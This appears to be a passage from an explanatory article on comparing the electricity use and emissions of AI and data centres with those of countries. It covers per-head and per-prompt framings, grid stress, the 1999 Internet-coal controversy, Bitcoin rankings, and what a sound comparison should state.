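The gap is wider in the United States. The 403 sites use 1.8% of the country's electricity but emit only about 0.5% of its carbon dioxide, because most American emissions come from burning fuel outside power stations. The data centres in the 2024 preprint used 4.59% of the country's electricity and produced 2.18% of its carbon emissions from energy and 1.66% of its greenhouse gas emissions. The two emissions percentages are probably too high because of the error in the carbon intensity, but the three percentages would stay in the same order after a correction.

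De Vries-Gao's paper has a similar contrast. He writes that AI's 23 GW approaches the United Kingdom's average power demand of 30.7 GW, but he compares AI's emissions with New York City's. The 23 GW is three-quarters of the UK's demand, while AI's 79.7 million tonnes of emissions are one and a half times New York's. A reader who remembers only the UK comparison might assume that AI also emits nearly as much as the UK, whose total emissions are several times New York City's.

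Unlike national inventories, city inventories usually include emissions from the electricity that residents and businesses use, even when the plants are far away. This is because a city has few power stations of its own. A city's total is therefore slightly more comparable to an AI total, since both assign power station emissions to the electricity's users. But New York's total also includes emissions from the gas that heats its buildings and the fuel its vehicles burn.

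Data centres worldwide use about as much electricity as France (477 TWh), but generating it emits more than six times as much carbon. At 58 g/kWh, France's electricity emits about 28 million tonnes a year, while the IEA's figure for data centres is 182 million tonnes. Data centres' emissions are higher because they draw on grids that burn much more coal and gas, while France generates most of its electricity in nuclear plants. The ratio would be far smaller against France's total emissions, which include those from cars, boilers and farms.

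*Climate Divide Data Centers*, a study by the German environmental research institute Öko-Institut, compares data centres with Germany on both electricity use and emissions. It puts their electricity use in 2025 at 485 TWh, nearly as much as Germany's entire demand, and their emissions at 170 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. It compares those emissions with only one part of Germany's total, because the total is several times larger.

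The 170 million tonnes also implies an intensity of about 350 g/kWh, a fifth below the 439 g/kWh that the IEA's figures imply for 2024. One year of grid improvement could explain at most a few per cent of that gap, so the rest must come from different assumptions about where the data centres are and how much carbon dioxide their local grids emit.

National inventories already include emissions from AI. When a data centre in Virginia draws power from an American gas plant, the plant's carbon dioxide appears in the American inventory. Adding AI to a list of emitting countries therefore counts the same emissions twice.

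## What comparisons with countries show and hide

A comparison can mislead readers even when both numbers are right, because the choice of country also affects the impression it gives. The 403 American data centres in the Harvard-led study use about 82 TWh a year, which is more than Denmark or Nigeria, which each use around 40 TWh. But Denmark is a small, rich country of about six million people, while Nigeria is the most populous country in Africa, with more than 200 million. The same estimate therefore gives readers a different picture depending on which country is named.

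### The case for naming a country

Few people have a feel for a terawatt-hour, but most have some idea of how big France is. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance publishes comparisons in its Bitcoin index to make its estimates easier to interpret and more meaningful to a wider audience. But on the index's *Comparisons* page, the centre warns that comparisons with countries need caution, because a country's emissions depend on its industries, wealth, energy sources and policies, and don't always follow its area or population. The centre thinks even a comparison that allowed for all of this would be of questionable value.

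Both the hope and the warning depend on what readers take from comparisons with countries. Cambridge hasn't reported testing this for its comparisons, and neither have the fact-checkers and data journalists who discuss such comparisons for AI, so either could be wrong.

Comparisons with countries also show growth. The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 270 TWh in 2020, between what Spain and Italy use, and 485 TWh in 2025, about what France uses. Their share of the world's electricity rises more slowly, because total use is growing too.

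AI companies disclose little about their energy use, which gives campaigners another reason to use these comparisons. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) note in *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, a Brookings Institution paper, that companies face few if any requirements to report consistently and verifiably how much energy they use to train models. The EU's AI Act is a partial exception. Legal analysts read it as requiring developers of general-purpose models to report their known or estimated energy consumption to the EU's AI Office.

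A striking comparison may well push companies to publish more, but people can also keep repeating it after its evidence is out of date. Tanner and colleagues cite an estimate that data centres could use nearly 1,050 TWh by 2026, which would make them the world's fifth-largest energy consumer, between Japan and Russia. The IEA's figure for 2025 is less than half that, and Gartner's forecast for 2026 is 565 TWh. The 1,050 TWh appears to be the top of an old IEA range that included cryptocurrency mining. "Energy consumer" is also wrong, because the ranking covers only electricity, which Our World in Data puts at about a fifth of the world's primary energy use. Data centres would rank much lower by total energy use, because countries also burn petrol, gas and coal directly.

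### Use per head

BestBrokers' total for ChatGPT, 22.15 TWh, is one and a half times Slovenia's electricity use, but ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, while Slovenia has about 2.1 million residents.

| | Yearly total (TWh) | People | Per person (kilowatt-hours a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | 14.3 | 2.1 million residents | 6,800 |
| ChatGPT, BestBrokers' estimate | 22.15 | 900 million users | 25 |
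| ChatGPT at Altman's 0.34 Wh per query | 0.40 | 900 million users | 0.44 |

Even on BestBrokers' estimate, the average ChatGPT user's chats take less than 0.4% of the electricity that the average Slovene uses. If everyone in Slovenia used ChatGPT that much, their chats would take about 0.05 TWh a year. If all 900 million ChatGPT users consumed as much electricity per person as Slovenes do, they would need 6,100 TWh a year, a third more than the United States uses.

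Kenya uses a little over 10 TWh of electricity a year, not far from Slovenia's total, but it has more than 50 million people, so the average is roughly 200 kilowatt-hours each. A headline could therefore rank ChatGPT above Kenya as well as Slovenia. On BestBrokers' estimate that would be true, mainly because Kenyans have so little electricity. Readers who don't know this will probably think it is true because ChatGPT uses so much.

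Dividing by users makes anything that many people share look small. The 485 TWh for all data centres comes to about 59 kilowatt-hours for each person on Earth, about what a 7-watt bulb uses if left on all year, but power stations still have to generate all of it. The Slovenian figure also covers a whole economy, while the ChatGPT figure covers a single service. Use per head is the right measure for someone wondering whether to feel guilty about using a chatbot, but planning power stations requires the total.

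### A share of the world's electricity

Our World in Data estimates that AI used about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, based on the IEA's figure of 155 TWh for AI-focused data centres. That is 0.1 to 0.2% of the world's primary energy. Ranked among countries by electricity use, AI would be 31st, level with Iraq, which makes its use sound much larger.

A large amount of electricity can be a small share of the world's total. The United Kingdom, for example, uses 321 TWh, which is 1% of the world's electricity. Shares, like totals, also depend on what is counted. In *The real climate and transformative impact of ICT*, Freitag, Berners-Lee and colleagues (2021) put digital technology's share of global greenhouse gas emissions at 1.8 to 2.8%, or 2.1 to 3.9% after adding the parts of the supply chain that the original studies had left out.

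Data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity but accounted for roughly 7% of the growth in the total. The IEA's estimate for data centres rose by 70 TWh between 2024 and 2025, while Ember's world total grew by an average of about 1,040 TWh a year between 2023 and 2025.

Writers who want to play down AI's consumption can also choose a convenient comparison. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024), several of whose authors worked at Google, said that digital appliances in homes, such as televisions and laptops, use more than ten times as much electricity as AI does in data centres. It took the IEA's figure for all data centres, 1% of the world's electricity, and multiplied it by AI's share of Google's own energy use, which was below 15% in each year from 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The result, under 0.15% of the world's electricity,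 is less than a third of the current estimate for 2025. The paper did add that a cluster of new data centres can be a problem for a local utility even if the global total is modest.

### Seconds of a microwave oven

Comparisons with household appliances make the same electricity use look trivial. Our World in Data equates Google's median of 0.24 Wh per Gemini prompt to running a microwave for less than a second or a television for ten seconds. Willison (2025), a software developer, calculated that Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh would power 5 to 10 seconds of Netflix streaming, using an IEA estimate for streaming's electricity use.

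These figures leave out the number of prompts. At 0.24 Wh each, ChatGPT's 1.17 trillion queries a year would use 0.28 TWh, as much as 32,000 one-kilowatt microwaves running day and night. Willison pointed out that his comparison omits training and the construction of data centres. It is also uneven, because the streaming estimate includes the internet connection and the viewer's screen, while per-prompt figures usually cover only the data centre.

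A short text prompt is the lightest use of AI. Our World in Data calculates that the average person in the European Union accounts for about 17,000 Wh of electricity a day, counting industry and offices, which is enough for 425 of the longest prompts. But Bahi estimates that a developer's full day with coding agents uses 2,150 Wh, enough to run a microwave for more than two hours and about an eighth of the EU average.

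Per-prompt comparisons can also exaggerate. In February 2025 a LinkedIn post claimed that using GPT-4 ten times a day for a year emits as much carbon dioxide as a flight from New York to Paris. Science Feedback's fact-check *Training and using ChatGPT uses a lot of energy* reproduced the calculation with the same online tool and got 992 kg. Changing the task from a short conversation to writing a tweet cut the result to 124 kg. Estimates for the flight ranged from 322 to 1,000 kg, depending on the calculator. The tool also counted emissions from making and disposing of the hardware, while the best-documented flight figure counted only the fuel.

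The fact-check was, if anything, too lenient. The tool's estimate for a single tweet was about 55 Wh, 160 times Altman's figure for an average query. At 0.34 Wh per prompt and the IEA's 439 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, ten prompts a day would emit about half a kilogram a year. GPT-4 probably used more energy than the models Altman was describing, and a conversation is longer than one prompt, but these differences can't plausibly explain a nearly 2,000-fold gap.

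### Location, peaks and power plants

Data centres worldwide use about as much electricity as France, but they are spread unevenly across many grids. According to Our World in Data, they use 1.6% of Europe's electricity but more than 20% of Ireland's, and 5% of American electricity but more than a quarter of Virginia's. Tanner and colleagues put the share at 42% in Frankfurt and nearly 80% in Dublin.

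Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, forecast where data centres will strain the power system most by 2030. They used language models to extract six large American companies' building plans from corporate reports, policy documents and news, then compared each region's data centre demand with its power supply. A ratio above 0.25 indicates high stress. Ireland is just under 0.5, Oregon is above 0.25 and Virginia is around it, while Texas, Japan and Australia stay below 0.10. Writers most often use Japan to convey how much electricity data centres will use in 2030, but it is one of the places where they would strain the grid least.

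The forecast for Ireland is probably too high. Chen and colleagues expect these companies alone to use more than 15 TWh a year there, but metered use by all data centres in Ireland was 7.7 TWh in 2025 and has been rising by about 0.7 TWh a year. They also wrongly equate the six companies' *increase* in electricity use by 2030 with the consumption of about 27 million American households. At 10,500 kilowatt-hours per household, that many households use 284 TWh, which falls within the companies' projected total of 239 to 295 TWh. The increase is 121 to 177 TWh, or the consumption of 12 to 17 million households.

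Grid operators also have to meet the highest demand of the year, which a yearly total doesn't reveal. In a trial at an Oracle data centre, software slowed or paused less urgent AI work and cut the site's power by 25% for three hours. Suppose a 1 GW site did this for 50 hours a year, whenever the grid was under most strain. Its yearly consumption would fall by only 0.14%, so it would still match the same country, but the grid would need 250 MW less during those hours. Tanner and colleagues report that researchers at Duke University estimated the grid could take on roughly 100 GW more data centres without new power plants if American data centres used less power during the few hours of highest demand.

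Comparisons with peak demand also need checking. Anthropic expects American AI to need 50 GW of capacity by 2028, which Tanner and colleagues describe as about twice New York City's peak demand. It is five times the 10 GW that *Fortune* gave for the city in summer.

A comparison with a country doesn't show which power plants supply the data centres. Tanner and colleagues give the electricity mix for 2024 as 40% gas, 24% renewables, 20% nuclear and 15% coal, without naming a region. These figures probably describe the United States, because they are close to the 38% gas and 15% coal that Guidi and colleagues found for American sites. Data centres worldwide depend more on coal.

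### The claim that the Internet used 8% of American electricity

In 1999 a similar argument began about the Internet. On 31 May, *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", in which Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote that creating, storing and moving two megabytes of data takes about a pound of coal (reproduced in Mills and Lovins, 1999, *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*). The article summarised a report Mills had written for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal-supply cooperative. Mills estimated that the Internet used 290 TWh a year, or 8% of American electricity, and that all computing used 13%. He expected computing's share to reach half within a decade.

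Mills's 1999 figure appeared in *USA Today*, the *Wall Street Journal* and congressional testimony, according to American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo*. The journalist Bryce reported that investment banks used it and that George W. Bush quoted it in a presidential campaign speech calling for more oil drilling. Mills cited the figure to argue against limits on coal, whereas writers today mostly cite large figures for AI to argue for limits on data centres.

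By September 1999, Amory Lovins of the Rocky Mountain Institute, an energy research group, was disputing the figures with Mills. *Initial comments on "The Internet Begins with Coal"* (Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues, 1999), a Berkeley Lab memo of 9 December, replaced Mills' assumptions with measurements where these were available and found overestimates of more than tenfold in some cases. Its corrections cut the Internet's total to about an eighth of Mills' estimate, or roughly 1% of American electricity. For example, Mills assumed that a PC and monitor drew 1,000 watts, but Berkeley Lab (2001) reported a measurement of 135 watts for a typical machine.

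Mills defended himself at a congressional hearing on 2 February 2000, arguing that PCs accounted for only about a fifth of the Internet's electricity consumption and that the rest was network equipment hidden in the "other" category of EIA's statistics (House Committee on Government Reform, *Kyoto and the Internet*, 2000). Koomey replied in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (2000) that just under two-thirds of that category was an accounting adjustment unrelated to equipment.

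At the same hearing, EIA's administrator, Jay Hakes, testified that PCs used about 2% of household electricity, and that even a sizeable error in that figure wouldn't make them a heavy load. His most damaging evidence was that total retail electricity sales had grown by 2.6% a year between 1985 and 1995, before most people were online, and by 2.1% a year since. On Mills' own figures, 2.1% growth is about 76 TWh a year. If the Internet had gone from almost nothing in 1995 to 290 TWh in 1998, it alone would have added more than that each year on average. This doesn't quite disprove the claim, because some of the equipment was already in use in 1995, and Koomey thought that conclusive proof from sales data would take several more years.

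Joseph Romm, a former energy official, argued the opposite at the hearing, saying that the Internet was reducing the country's need for energy and that EIA's forecasts were too high. Hakes said neither argument was convincing enough to change the forecasts.

In a full count published in 2001, Berkeley Lab estimated that office and network equipment used 74 TWh, about 2% of American electricity. Including telephone exchanges and the manufacture of computers and chips raised the share to 3%. Computing has never used close to half of the country's electricity, and American data centres used 4.4% in 2023.

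The test that refuted Mills' claim now gives a different result for data centres. In Ireland, metered data show that data centres caused about three-quarters of the growth in electricity consumption over a decade, and American electricity use is rising again after two decades of almost no growth. Mills is still part of the debate, and testified to Congress about AI's electricity use in April 2025 (Mills, 2025, *Testimony of Mark P. Mills*).

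### Bitcoin's place in the rankings

The first academic estimate of Bitcoin's power use, by Karl O'Dwyer and David Malone in 2014, gave a range of 0.01 to 10 GW and named 3 GW, about Ireland's average electricity demand, as plausible. *Estimating Bitcoin Electricity Use* (Koomey, 2019), a review funded by the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, found no explanation for choosing 3 GW. Over a year, the range runs from 0.09 TWh, a tenth of what Belize uses, to 88 TWh, which is Finland's consumption, so the estimate could have been matched to almost any country in between.

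Koomey also criticized Digiconomist, de Vries' website, whose estimates were about twice as high as those he considered most credible. The site assumed that miners spend 60% of their revenue on electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour. Its estimate stayed at exactly 73.12 TWh from July to November 2018, although the price of Bitcoin varied by more than 40% over those months. Coin Center had an interest in lower numbers, but anyone can check this criticism against the site's published series.

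The best-known ranking dates from February 2021, when Cambridge's index put Bitcoin's electricity use at 121.36 TWh a year. That was just above Argentina's 121 TWh and well above the Netherlands' 108.8 TWh, according to ForkLog's *Bitcoin mining outstrips Argentina in electricity use*. IFLScience's *Bitcoin mining now uses more electricity than Argentina* ranked Bitcoin 30th among countries.

Bitcoin used less than 121 TWh in 2021. That figure was a yearly rate based on conditions during a price surge, and the same model's full-year total was 104.0 TWh, below Argentina and the Netherlands. In August 2023, Cambridge lowered the 2021 figure to 89.0 TWh. Neumueller (2023) explains in *Bitcoin electricity consumption* that the old model gave equal weight to every type of machine that was profitable and less than five years old. When the price rose, old and inefficient machines became profitable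 on paper, so the model assumed that miners were using them. But miners had so many new machines that some were sitting in warehouses. The model was therefore least accurate when the price was high, which was also when journalists were most interested.

Supporters of Bitcoin had their own comparisons. Coin Center's *Understanding Bitcoin's energy use* compared Bitcoin's 110 TWh with both the Netherlands (111 TWh) and the world's electronics on standby (124 TWh). Cambridge similarly compared its revised figure for 2022, 95.5 TWh, with Belgium, the Netherlands and tumble dryers. Using both a country and a familiar waste of electricity gives readers two impressions of Bitcoin's consumption, but neither shows whether Bitcoin is worth the electricity.

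### What a sound comparison states

A reader can check a comparison if the writer gives:

- what the AI total counts, such as chips, whole servers or buildings with their cooling, and whether it includes other computing or cryptocurrency mining;
- the year each figure covers, and whether the AI total is an estimate for that year, a forecast or a rate on one date;
- whether any figure in gigawatts is an average, a peak or a planned capacity;
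- who published the national figure, and whether it includes grid losses;
- the range of the AI total, and which countries match its two ends;
- a share beside the country, either of the world's electricity or of the local grid's.

The IEA estimates that the world's data centres, excluding cryptocurrency mining, used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, or 1.5% of the world's total. France's demand that year, including grid losses, was 477 TWh, according to Ember. Other estimates for data centres run from 362 to about 640 TWh, a range that stretches from a little above the United Kingdom's demand to South Korea's. A writer can therefore fairly say that data centres use "about as much as France" but can't give them an exact rank among countries.
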